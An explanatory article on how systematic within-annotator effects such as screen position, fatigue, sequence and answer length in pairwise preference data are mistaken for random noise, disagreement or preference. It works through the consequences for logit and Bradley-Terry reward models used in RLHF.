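# Systematic within-annotator effects mistaken for random noise in pairwise preference data

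## Pairwise choices and the noise term that explains them

Pairwise preference data record which of two options a person picked. Economists collect them by offering people two gambles, health researchers by describing two states of health, and AI developers by showing people two answers from a chatbot. The person choosing is called a respondent in survey research and an annotator in AI development. Analysts use many such picks to estimate how much people value each option. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, the estimates are scores that a program called a reward model gives to each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

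People who face the same pair twice often pick differently the second time. Statistical models of choice allow for this with a random term, which also absorbs whatever the analyst did not measure. Part of that term is systematic, because a person's answers can shift in a regular way with the side of the screen on which an option appears, tiredness, or the previous pair. An analyst who leaves these influences out of the model will mistake them for chance, disagreement between people, or the preference itself.

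Suppose an annotator compares two chatbot answers to a question about a sore knee. She picks answer A in the morning, but picks B when she sees the same pair again in the afternoon. The answers may have switched sides on the screen. The pair just before may have included an answer so good that it changed what she expected. A is twice as long as B, and after judging two hundred other pairs, she may have stopped reading long answers to the end. Perhaps a timer was running. She may have learned something about knees in between, in which case her preference really did change. Or nothing may have changed, and the answers were so close that she could have picked either. She may also have recognised the pair, been unable to decide, and picked each answer once. An analyst who knows only that she picked A and then B can't tell these explanations apart.

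### The logit choice model

The usual way to handle such a record starts from utility, a single number for how much the annotator values an option. Let d be the utility of A minus the utility of B. The logit choice model is then

P(A over B) = logistic(s × d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

where s is a positive number, the scale. Put differently, the log odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal s times d. When the product is 0 the annotator picks A half the time. At 1 she picks it 73% of the time, at 2 it is 88%, and at 3 it is 95%.

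The logistic formula follows if the annotator picks the option for which utility plus an error is larger, and the errors are independent draws from one particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), always with the same spread. Stathopoulos works through the derivation and its two limits in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, lecture slides on transport choice. As the scale s falls to zero, the variance of the errors grows without bound and every choice becomes a coin flip. As s grows, the errors vanish and the annotator always picks the better option. The scale is therefore inversely related to the error variance, which Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, thought marketing researchers had generally failed to notice.

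Economists who study risky choice use the same model. A person chooses gamble x over gamble y when the utility of x minus the utility of y, plus an error, is above zero, so mistakes are most common when the gambles are nearly equal in value. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927 and calls the pattern a strength-of-preference effect.

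For pairs, the logit model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, the standard basis of reward models. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, each chatbot answer has a latent strength, and people's picks are a noisy reflection of these strengths. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people picked tend to score above the ones they rejected. The scale no longer appears in this model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has to set it to 1 to derive the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one.

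### Why the scale and the utility difference come as one number

Fixing s at 1 is a convention rather than a claim about people, and it is unavoidable because choice probabilities depend only on the product of s and d. An annotator picks A 88% of the time with a scale of 1 and a utility difference of 2, a scale of 2 and a difference of 1, or a scale of one half and a difference of 4. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states more generally that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature (1 divided by s) by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. More data of the same kind will therefore not separate s from d.

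Analysts resolve this by assumption, and most set s to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* instead makes the weights add up to 1, which leaves the temperature free to vary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes another approach, a calibration reward function, which uses options whose utilities the analyst knows from a source other than the choices. Stathopoulos warns that the scale still exists even when nobody can identify it.

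Comparisons between groups are somewhat easier. An analyst can fix the scale of one group and estimate the others relative to it. A larger scale multiplies all of a group's utility weights by the same factor, as *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows for individual patients. But this works only if the groups share the same tastes. Otherwise, a real difference in what people value can be mistaken for a difference in scale.

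Using a single scale for all pairs is a further assumption, and it can produce a wrong ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three options, roughly as follows. Annotators pick A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C also 52.5%, and B over C 62%. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. A Bradley-Terry model with one scale, fitted to these shares with equal weight on each pair, gives utilities of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B above A, though a majority chose A over B when comparing them directly.

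A low product of s and d shows only that an annotator's picks do not follow the estimated utilities closely. She may be careless, noisy or irrational, but none of these traits is in the formula. Another reason may be an influence that the analyst left out, which shrinks the estimated differences toward zero (attenuation). The RLHF survey nevertheless calls the scale s a rationality coefficient and describes the annotator at the low end as highly irrational, someone who acts purely at random. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a marketing article, similarly describes choice as "simply more random for some consumers than others".

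### Three kinds of variation

It takes exact definitions to keep the possible causes apart.

Random noise is variation in an annotator's answers to the same pair that is independent from one occasion to the next. A within-annotator effect is a change in one annotator's answers that depends systematically on how she saw the pair, when she saw it, or what she saw before it. Heterogeneity means stable differences between annotators, either in what they value (taste) or in how consistently they choose (scale).

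One line of algebra holds all of this. For annotator i on a given occasion,

log odds of A = s_i × d_i + e_i(occasion)

Heterogeneity is variation in s and d between people. The within-annotator effect is e, which changes with the circumstances of the occasion. Noise is the randomness that remains once the log odds are fixed. Circumstances can also change the scale. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a study of Dutch survey data, starts from the hypothesis that the error variance changes with a task's place in the sequence, and treats such a change as a difference in behaviour, separate from differences in preference. By the definitions above, this change is a within-annotator effect, even though it appears as more or less noise.

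We can test the definitions on three extreme cases. In the first, an annotator flips a coin for every pair. In the second, an annotator always picks the answer on the left. In the third, there are two annotators, one who always picks A and one who always picks B. Each annotator sees the pair many times, with A on the left half the time. We can calculate the percentages from these descriptions alone.

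| Case | Share of picks that go to A | Same pick when the pair returns in the same order | Same pick when the pair returns with sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Two consistent annotators who disagree | 50% (pooled) | 100% | 100% |

In each case A and B both get 50% of the picks, so an analyst who looks only at that share will conclude that they are equally good. Chance is the right explanation only for the coin-flipper, whose scale is zero. (An annotator who is exactly indifferent between A and B gives the same record on this pair, but not on a pair where one answer is plainly better.) The two annotators who disagree show no noise, and their 50% comes from combining opposite preferences.

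The annotator who always clicks left is hard to classify. Anyone who knows which side A was on can predict her choice perfectly. But if a computer chose the sides at random and nobody recorded them, her choices between A and B are independent from one occasion to the next, given the pair, so they exactly meet the definition of random noise.

### Noise depends on what the analyst recorded

The econometrics text *Static Discrete Choice Models* describes the error term as something the person choosing observes but the econometrician does not. The error therefore reflects what the analyst doesn't know. For the left-clicker, as for any annotator, more complete records make it smaller without any change in the annotator.

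According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the preference datasets open to outside analysts typically contain the request, the two answers and the annotator's choice, often with timestamps and sometimes with annotator identities. They usually don't record what the annotator had seen earlier, how long she had been working or when she took breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that an annotator's state under strain changes what she rewards, a hypothesis they have yet to test. Their formal point doesn't depend on that hypothesis. If states vary independently and centre on a stable preference, they act like extra label noise, which a larger dataset tends to average away. If they consistently shift choices in one direction, collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift.

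Suppose an annotator picks A 75% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this can reflect a weak preference and that training a reward model on it can be defensible. In the logit model, such a preference means that s times d is about 1.1. But she would reach the same 75% by always picking A when it is on the left and flipping a coin when it is on the right. Ghafouri and colleagues object that random utility models do not distinguish a weak preference from this kind of variation, or from the answers of people who have no preference and reply only because someone asked. In two RLHF datasets, they found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Noise centred on a common view should not have these effects. The result makes it hard to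 treat inconsistency as harmless, though it does not prove within-annotator effects, since the excluded annotators may also have had different tastes.

Giving the model more freedom to fit the data helps only up to a point. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that if every pair may have its own shift and scale, any set of utilities can reproduce the observed choice probabilities. The extra terms must therefore depend on something the analyst recorded, such as the side on which an option appeared or the time of the choice.

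### People who choose inconsistently on purpose

Some inconsistency seems to be deliberate rather than a result of error or presentation. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015 manuscript, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva had 80 students choose between lotteries. In one part, the same questions appeared three times, far apart, without warning and displayed identically, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one. In another part, the students knew that each question would appear three times in a row, and 71% still varied their answers. Only one randomly drawn round counted for payment, so they gained nothing by spreading their choices across different bets. About 29% paid a small fee at least once to have a computer flip a coin for them. Most of those who varied their answers to questions repeated in a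 row said afterwards that they had meant to, often to hedge.

Such a person is not a coin-flipper in the table's sense. If she picks A because she has just picked B, her answers depend on one another, whereas random noise is independent from one answer to the next.

Researchers dispute how much ordinary inconsistency has this origin. Agranov and Ortoleva saw variation almost only on questions they had classed as hard, and reported that utility differences explained little of it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a flaw in the design. The hard questions had very small utility differences and the easy ones had large differences, with none in between, so the label "hard" captured the effect of closeness. When they added 30 intermediate pairs, closeness predicted inconsistency well. In their third experiment, participants chose to pay for a coin flip only 4.5% of the time,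 and 165 of the 221 never did. Evidence on the other side comes from *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025), which repeated the original design with new lotteries and 109 students. For hard pairs, its measure of switching fell from 38.4% to 27.1% when the repeats were consecutive and obvious, so forgetting leaves much of the switching unexplained.

Deliberate randomisation exists, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge, but their case against it as the main source of inconsistency in spaced, unannounced repeats seems stronger. Annotators who label chatbot answers mostly see repeats of this kind, and because they are paid per label, they have no gamble to hedge.

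### Five within-annotator effects

An analyst can hope to separate an effect from noise only if it varies with something that can be recorded. Five such effects come up often.

A position effect, written g, is a shift in the log odds toward the option in one slot, such as the left or the first. A session effect is a change in judgments as the annotator completes more pairs, due to fatigue or learning. A sequence effect is the influence of earlier pairs or answers on the current one, including anchoring, where an early item sets the standard for later ones. A length effect is a shift toward the longer or shorter response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a limitation of Bradley-Terry reward models because a longer answer is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. Time pressure cuts reading short and, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, encourages snap judgments.

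Length differs from the other effects because it stays the same when a pair is repeated. The side an answer appears on, the time of day, the preceding pair and time pressure can all change between showings, so each can make an annotator contradict herself. An annotator who always favours the longer answer, however, will look perfectly consistent, and repeating the pair will not show whether she preferred the answer's content or its length.

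## How one ignored effect can look like noise, disagreement or preference

Position is the easiest of these effects to follow through the arithmetic, because an answer can occupy only one of two slots. Let z be +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The logit choice model then gains one term:

P(A over B) = logistic(s × d + g × z)

A positive g raises the log odds of whichever answer comes first.

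Suppose that for one annotator and one pair, s × d is 1.5 and the position effect g is 1. These values are made up, and g = 1 is not an estimate of how strong position effects usually are. Without a position effect, she would pick A 81.8% of the time. With it, her preference for A stays the same, but she picks A 92.4% of the time when it comes first (log odds of 2.5) and 62.2% of the time when it comes second (log odds of 0.5).

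### Three readings of one behaviour

Suppose first that software shows the answers in random order and the analyst ignores the order. A comes first half the time, so the annotator picks it in 77.3% of cases, the average of 92.4% and 62.2%. That corresponds to log odds of 1.23, 18% below the true 1.5. This attenuation looks like noise. An analyst who fixes s at 1 will underestimate the utility difference, and one who already knows d will underestimate the annotator's consistency.

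Two pushes that are equal and opposite in log odds do not cancel in percentage terms, because the logistic curve flattens as it nears 100%. Starting from 81.8%, a push of +1 adds about 11 percentage points, while a push of −1 subtracts about 20.

Psychophysicists, who measure how finely people can tell stimuli apart, ran into the same problem when asking observers which of two lines is longer or which of two tones lasted longer. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2011), in *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks*, credit Ulrich and Vorberg with the point that such data mix trials from two presentation orders, each with its own response curve. The pooled curve is the average of the two. Fitting a single curve to the mixture may badly contaminate the estimate of the difference limen, the gap an observer needs to judge correctly 75% of the time. A large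 difference limen corresponds to a low scale. To avoid this contamination, Ulrich and Vorberg fitted a separate curve for each order.

In a conjoint experiment in political science, respondents choose between two profiles, such as two candidates, whose attributes the researcher varies at random. According to Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, most researchers ignore which profile was on the left, although they could code the side as one more attribute. Clayton and colleagues' model assumes that each respondent has a definite preference and reports the opposite with probability τ, the swapping error. The estimate of τ therefore includes any effect of profile order. The annotator in the example prefers A, so this model would count 22.7% of her picks as errors, compared with 18.2% if position did not affect her choices.

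Now suppose the software fixes the order for each annotator, so that annotator 1 always sees A first and annotator 2 always sees it second. They have the same tastes, the same scale and the same g, but annotator 1 picks A 92.4% of the time and annotator 2 picks it 62.2% of the time. Their estimated log odds are 2.5 and 0.5, so annotator 1 seems to like A far more. Collecting more pairs may not reveal the mistake. If A comes from a new chatbot and B from an old one, and annotator 1 always sees the new chatbot's response first while annotator 2 always sees it second, then their log odds differ by 2 on every pair. A stable difference in how much they like the new chatbot would produce the same data.

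If everyone sees A first, each annotator picks A 92.4% of the time, and there is no disagreement between them to explain. The estimated log odds are 2.5, so the position effect looks like a stronger preference for A. The effect can also reverse the apparent preference. Annotators who slightly prefer B, with s × d = −0.5, still pick A 62.2% of the time when A always comes first.

When both annotators see A first, the position effect also raises their agreement. Two identical annotators who answer independently would agree 70.2% of the time without the effect and 86.0% of the time with it. Researchers who treat agreement as a sign of good labels will therefore prefer the data with the uncorrected bias.

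| What the annotators see (s × d = 1.5, g = 1) | Share of picks that go to A | Estimated log odds | Agreement between two annotators | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random order, drawn separately for each | 77.3% | 1.23 | 64.9% | Noise |
| Annotator 1 sees A first, annotator 2 sees it second | 92.4% and 62.2% | 2.5 and 0.5 | 60.4% | Different tastes |
| Everyone sees A first | 92.4% | 2.5 | 86.0% | A strong shared preference |

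Collecting more labels does not remove the effect of order when everyone sees the same order, nor does it remove the consistent shift in annotators' state that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. Correlation between annotators makes estimates of such a shift less precise but does not change its expected size. A reward model that fits the choice shares exactly then includes the shift in its rewards. In their illustration, when a pair's choice share moves from 50% to 53%, its reward difference grows by 0.12. In the example, the share moves from 81.8% to 92.4% and the reward difference grows by 1.

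### An annotator who looks half as consistent

Annotators can differ in how strongly position affects them. A second annotator with the same tastes and scale, but with g = 2, picks A 97.1% of the time when it comes first and 37.8% when it comes second. In random order this averages 67.4%, and the estimated log odds are 0.73.

An annotator with no position effect would give 1.5. If the analyst fits a separate scale for each annotator but leaves out the slot, the second annotator's estimated scale will be about half that of the unbiased one. She will appear noisy, though her answers are no more random than anyone else's once the slot is known. This apparent scale heterogeneity comes from a difference in g.

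The mistake matters if the project drops or down-weights annotators with a low estimated scale. Fisher information measures how much each answer narrows down an estimate, here of s × d. If the analyst records the slot and knows this annotator's g from her other answers, each of her answers carries 88% as much information as one from the unbiased annotator. Without the slot, each carries only 53% as much, even if the analyst uses the correct formula for the mixture. Most of her apparent weakness as an annotator therefore comes from the missing slot data, which the project could have recorded.

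The same goes for reliability ceilings, the limits analysts set on how well any model could predict a person's choices. A reward model given her exact utilities would predict A every time and be right 67.4% of the time, so an analyst might conclude that the remaining third is unpredictable. But a model also given the slot would predict whichever response came first and be right 79.7% of the time.

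### How much the estimates shrink

With two equally common slots, there is an exact formula for the log odds that an analyst will find after ignoring order. Write x for s × d and k for (e^g + e^(−g)) / 2. Then

estimated log odds = x + ln[(e^x + k) / (1 + k × e^x)]

When g is zero, k is 1 and the estimate is right. When g is not zero, k is larger than 1 and the logarithm has the opposite sign to x, so the estimate is too close to zero. When x is zero, the logarithm is also zero, so two equally good answers still get equal shares.

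For small g there is a simpler approximation. The average of two points on a curve differs from the midpoint by about g²/2 times the curvature there. On the logistic curve the curvature is p(1−p)(1−2p), where p is the share that A would get without a position effect. Dividing by p(1−p) converts the change in the share into a change in log odds:

shift in log odds ≈ −g² × (2p − 1) / 2

In the example, this gives a shift of −0.32, while the exact shift is −0.27. At g = 0.5 the two are close, at −0.079 and −0.076. At g = 2 the approximation is too inaccurate to use, giving −1.27 when the exact shift is −0.77. There is a similar result for treatments in medical statistics. *Meta-analysis under imbalance in measurement of confounders in cohort studies* reports that Gail and colleagues used a second-order Taylor series to find the bias from omitting weak covariates in a randomised comparison, and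 that the bias was toward zero for the logistic model.

The approximation also implies that the shrinkage is not a uniform rescaling, because close pairs shrink by a larger percentage than lopsided ones. For close pairs, 2p − 1 is about x/2, so the estimate loses a fraction of about g²/4 of x. For lopsided pairs, 2p − 1 cannot exceed 1, so the loss levels off as x grows. (The exact limit is ln k, or 0.43 when g is 1.)

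| True log odds (s × d) | Estimate when g = 1 | Estimate when g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 (79% of the true value) | 0.21 (43%) |
| 1.5 | 1.23 (82%) | 0.73 (48%) |
| 3.0 | 2.61 (87%) | 1.83 (61%) |

Neither a single scale nor a single swapping error rate can undo this. In Clayton and colleagues' model, an error rate τ that is unrelated to preference multiplies every share's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2τ. A position effect of 1, by contrast, reduces that distance by 20% when s × d is 0.5 but by only 5% when s × d is 3.

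Other influences, such as the effect of earlier pairs, may vary continuously from one occasion to the next instead of coming in two equal sizes. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, gave the general result for omitted variables in binary models, and Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces it. When the analyst leaves out an influence, it becomes part of the error and increases the error's variance. But setting s to 1 fixes that variance at about 3.29 in the model, so the estimated coefficients shrink instead. If the omitted term has variance v and is unrelated to the variables in the model, the coefficients are multiplied by about 1/√(1 + v/3.29). In linear regression, the same omission would leave the coefficients unbiased.

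The factor matches variances but takes no account of the changed shape of the error. For an omitted term with a normal distribution, Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) proposed a closer approximation for the logit:

estimated coefficient ≈ true coefficient / √(1 + 0.346v)

The constant is the square of 16√3/(15π). *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* divides the variance by 2.89, which is equivalent. The number 2.89 is 1.7 squared and comes from the relation between the logistic and normal distributions.

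Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, tested the formula on simulated patients from different medical centres. Each centre had a normally distributed effect, which was unknown for patients from a new centre. In the case with the strongest centre effects, where v was about 1.4, predictions that set the unknown effect to zero were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.79 (1 is ideal). Shrinking the coefficients with the formula raised the slope to 0.96. Centre effects are stable, while a within-annotator effect changes between occasions, but the averaging is the same.

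A position effect is not normally distributed, and the formula understates how much it lowers the estimate. With g = 1, the variance v is 1, and the formula predicts an estimate of 1.29, while the exact answer is 1.23. With g = 2, it predicts 0.97, while the exact answer is 0.73. Cramer found the same pattern in simulations. He generated 3,000 choices at a time from two unrelated variables with equal coefficients, left one variable out, and repeated this 100 times for each of several distributions. One of the omitted variables was +1.81 half the time and −1.81 the other half, which is the form a position effect takes when the order is random. The remaining coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.61, although the variance formula predicted about 0.70. The other distributions, which had the same variance, gave coefficients between 0.66 and 0.70.

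### Whether the smaller estimate is a mistake

Some statisticians would object to calling 1.23 an error. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which the treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10. The patients' baseline log odds are spread evenly between −10 and 10. For the whole population, the odds ratio is about 1.6. There is no confounding, and a larger trial would not change the result. The two odds ratios measure different effects, one among patients with the same baseline and the other across the whole population. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility.

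By this reasoning, 1.23 correctly describes how the annotator chooses when the order is random and nobody accounts for it. Daniel and colleagues also note that the two kinds of odds ratio have the same null. If s × d is zero, both estimates are zero, so a test of whether annotators prefer either answer remains valid.

In Cramer's simulations, omitting a variable shrank the coefficients of the remaining variables but hardly changed their average effect on the probability of a choice. When the ±1.81 variable was omitted, the average effect stayed at 0.121, because the fitted probabilities moved toward 50%, where a given change in log odds changes the probability more. He thinks most applied work can tolerate the remaining misfit.

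The defence works for an analyst who wants to know how often people pick A under this particular procedure, but not for one who treats 1.23 as s × d, because that number also depends on g. A new screen layout that reduced g to zero would raise the estimate to 1.5 without changing what the annotators value. Cramer himself warns that estimates from analyses with different error variances are not directly comparable, and Daniel and colleagues make the same point about pooling studies that adjusted for different covariates. Most uses of preference data involve such comparisons between annotators, datasets or pairs.

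### Whether random order is enough

The case for randomising the order and then forgetting about it can be spelled out in four steps.

1. Random order puts A first in half of its showings, whichever answer is better.
2. Coming first helps A exactly as much as it helps B.
3. The two pushes therefore cancel in the ranking, and A gets more than half of the picks only if annotators prefer it.
4. Whatever is left of the position effect is random noise, and more labels will average it out.

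Randomisation produces the even split only in the long run. If four annotators judge a pair and the software draws the order separately for each, there is a one in eight chance that all four see the same answer first. A pair with a single label is judged in only one order. These imbalances even out across thousands of pairs, but they can mislead an analyst who looks at individual pairs or at an annotator with few labels. Counterbalancing removes them by showing each pair equally often in both orders.

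Randomizing the order cannot guarantee that coming first helps A and B equally, which is an assumption about people. In balanced data, A gets more than half of the pooled picks exactly when its log odds in the two orders add up to more than zero. With a symmetric effect they are x + g and x − g, so the sum is 2x and g drops out. But suppose A is slightly better, with x = 0.2, and coming first adds 0.3 to the log odds of A but 1.0 to those of B, perhaps because B has a striking opening that makes the next answer seem dull. A's log odds are then 0.5 when it comes first and −0.8 when it comes second, so it gets only 46.6% of the picks despite being the better answer.

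Psychophysical experiments give some reason to doubt that presentation order acts as a simple constant push. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) reports a meta-analysis in which people discriminated better or worse depending on whether the fixed standard came before or after the stimulus that varied. In the logit model, this would mean a different scale for each order. A single shared scale would then be wrong, though the difference in scale alone would not reverse the ranking of two options. The studies used stimuli presented one after another, such as durations, so it is still unknown whether order also affects sensitivity when people compare chatbot answers.

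Even with a symmetric effect, the pooled share shows only which answer seems better to the annotator. Randomising the order cancels effects that depend on an answer's position, but not those that depend on the answer itself. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana illustrate this with an experiment by Armstrong and Marks (1997), in which observers compared vertical and horizontal lines, with equal numbers of trials in each order. When the lines were the same length, observers judged the vertical one longer in 88% to 96% of trials.

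With more than two options, the ranking can be wrong for another reason. Suppose annotators with g = 1 compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, always in random order, and nobody compares A with B. The true log odds are 2.9 for A over C, 1.5 for B over D and 1.5 for D over C, so B is 3.0 above C and 0.1 above A. When the analyst ignores order, the estimates settle at 2.51, 1.23 and 1.23. A Bradley-Terry model adds the last two to get 2.45 for B over C, and so ranks A above B. The gap between B and C shrinks more because it is the sum of two smaller gaps, and ignoring order shrinks smaller gaps by a larger percentage. This cannot happen if all annotators share one symmetric position effect and every pair of options is compared equally often, but a project with many options may not collect every comparison.

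Collecting more labels does not average out a position effect, even in the simplest case. In the main example, the estimate converges to 1.23 instead of 1.5 as the number of labels grows. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that independent shifts centred on a stable preference average out, but this is true only if the shifts are centred in the probability of a choice. When the order is random, a position effect has a mean of zero in the log odds but lowers the average probability from 81.8% to 77.3%, so it changes what is being estimated.

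Training a chatbot uses the size of reward differences as well as their sign, so errors in size matter even when the ranking is correct. Developers commonly add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original chatbot. In the idealised solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, changing the reward difference between two answers by d multiplies the chatbot's odds of producing one over the other by e^(d/λ). With λ = 0.1, a reward difference of 1.23 instead of 1.5 makes the odds of A over B about 15 times lower. The developer could compensate for a uniform shrinkage by lowering λ, but if the estimates lose 21% for a close pair and 13% for a lopsided one, no single value of λ will correct both.

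## Position within the pair

The calculations so far have treated the position effect as a constant g, added to the log odds of whichever answer is in the first slot. Psychologists have long studied effects of this kind, mostly with simpler stimuli than chatbot answers. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, observed that when people lift two weights one after the other, the order affects which one they judge heavier. He called this the time-order error. Researchers have since found it in hearing, vision and taste, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*.

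Later experiments suggest that order can affect choices in more than one way. It may bias every choice toward one position, influence the choice only when the annotator can't decide, or change how small a difference she can detect.

### A constant pull and a pull on close calls

In a typical experiment, people compare a fixed stimulus, the standard, with a comparison stimulus that varies from trial to trial. The researcher plots how often people judge the comparison to be larger. A constant bias toward one position shifts this curve sideways without changing its slope. Psychophysicists call this shift a Type A effect or Fechner's time-order error, and it corresponds to g in the logit model.

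García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe a different process. People who notice a clear difference report it, and people who are unsure guess, with a bias toward one slot. To put this in the terms used here, let x be s × d, and suppose that on each occasion the annotator perceives x plus a random error. If the result is above a threshold δ, she picks A. If it is below −δ, she picks B. In between she guesses, and picks the first slot with probability ξ. With logistic errors, her choices when A comes first follow

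P(A over B) = ξ × logistic(x + δ) + (1 − ξ) × logistic(x − δ)

When A comes second, ξ and 1 − ξ swap. If ξ is one half, the order makes no difference. If ξ is 1, only logistic(x + δ) remains, which is the formula for a constant pull with g = δ. So an annotator who settles every doubtful case in favour of the first slot makes the same choices as one who always gives that slot a fixed bonus.

Lopsided pairs make it hard to tell a constant pull from a bias that affects only close calls. The close-call bias should disappear in these pairs, but the constant pull also shrinks considerably when measured in percentages. With g = 1, two equally good answers each get 73% of the picks when they come first and 27% when they come second. When x is 3, the better answer gets 98% when it comes first and 88% when it comes second.

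Researchers therefore have to compare how well each model's whole curve fits the data. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* made this comparison for 19 groups of data from perceptual tasks, all with a significant decisional bias. A constant shift fitted better than the indecision model in 18 of the 19, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. It also fitted better than a simpler version of that model in all 19. This favours a constant shift as the default assumption, though the judgments were about simple visual stimuli, and chatbot answers may leave people undecided more often.

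### When order changes how finely people discriminate

Order can also change the slope of the curve, which psychophysicists call a Type B effect. A flatter curve means a higher difference limen and so a lower scale. Ellinghaus and colleagues trace the first observation to Lillie Martin and Georg Müller, who found that people judged lifted weights more accurately when the standard came first and the varying weight second. An analyst who fitted a separate scale for each order would conclude that the same person chose more randomly in one order than in the other.

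In the meta-analysis by Ellinghaus and colleagues, the difference limen was lower on average when the standard came first. The standardised difference was −0.61 for judgments of duration (95% confidence interval −0.82 to −0.40) and −0.86 for other attributes such as brightness, which had far fewer experiments. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had argued that the effect came from fitting the wrong curves. Ellinghaus and colleagues reply that the studies used too many different methods for one fitting error to explain the effect in all of them, which seems right.

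Memory is a likely mechanism. A person's memory of the first stimulus drifts toward the average magnitude of all the stimuli in the task, as *Prior and Present Evidence* explains for vibrations on the skin. This drift makes the two stimuli seem more different if it moves the first away from the second, and more similar if it moves the first closer to the second.

Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, turn this idea into a formula. In their model, people compare two blends, each made of a stimulus and a reference level built up from experience. Suppose both slots share one reference level, and let a and b be how far the utilities of A and B lie above it. In logit form, the model becomes

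log odds of A when A comes first = w1 × a − w2 × b + g0

log odds of A when A comes second = w2 × a − w1 × b − g0

Here w1 and w2 are the weights, including the scale, of the first and second slots, and g0 is a constant bias. If memory pulls the first answer toward the reference level, w1 is smaller than w2.

Let B be a standard at the reference level, so that b is zero. The annotator then gives A's utility the weight w2 when A comes second and w1 when it comes first. With w1 = 0.6 and w2 = 1, her scale appears to fall by 40% when A moves to the first slot. This is the Type B effect, and it could matter to a project that compares every new chatbot with the same baseline.

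Most labelling projects have no fixed standard, only two answers to a question. The same weights then produce a position effect that varies from pair to pair. Half the difference between the two lines above is

g = g0 + (w1 − w2) × (a + b) / 2

If w1 is smaller than w2, the annotator's impression of the first answer shifts more toward the average. This favors the second answer when both are better than the annotator expects, and the first when both are worse.

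The direction of the position effect is hard to predict for text. Hellström and colleagues had 65 students compare bursts of noise and 55 compare the gaps between flashes of light, with standards lasting from a tenth of a second to a second. For the short standards, the students discriminated better when the standard came second, the reverse of the usual pattern. Ellinghaus and colleagues' estimate for standards under half a second is −0.23, with an interval that includes zero. Any drift in memory should also be weaker for text, because an annotator can scroll back to the first answer, while participants in these experiments can't replay a tone.

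### Measurements from people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected judgments of chatbot answers from three to five annotators per pair. The six options ranged from "much better" for Response 1 to "much better" for Response 2, with no option for a tie. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. Response 2 was preferred in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the remaining tasks, the average rounded to zero.

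Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may favour the answer they read last, or stronger chatbots may have supplied Response 2 more often. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and lower in 33.9%. These ratings don't show which explanation is right, because annotators could see both answers when they gave them.

The strength of the preferences is more informative. Response 2 was "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, a ratio of 1.25. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 23.1% and 21.7% for stronger preferences, a ratio of 1.06. A uniform shift toward Response 2 should instead make the ratio rise with the strength of the preference. On a normal curve with the mean and spread that Wang and colleagues report, it would be about 1.04 for slight preferences, 1.09 one step further out and 1.14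 at the extreme. The data look more like the result of annotators leaning toward the second answer when they had to choose but couldn't decide. This is weak evidence, because averaging over annotators blurs the steps of the preference scale, and chatbots that were only a little stronger could produce a similar pattern.

Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks with a winner. Even if position caused the whole difference between the slots, that share alone would not determine the size of g, the pull toward the second slot. If the answers in every pair were equally good, g would be 0.13. If every pair had true log odds of 3 in one direction or the other, g would be about 0.7.

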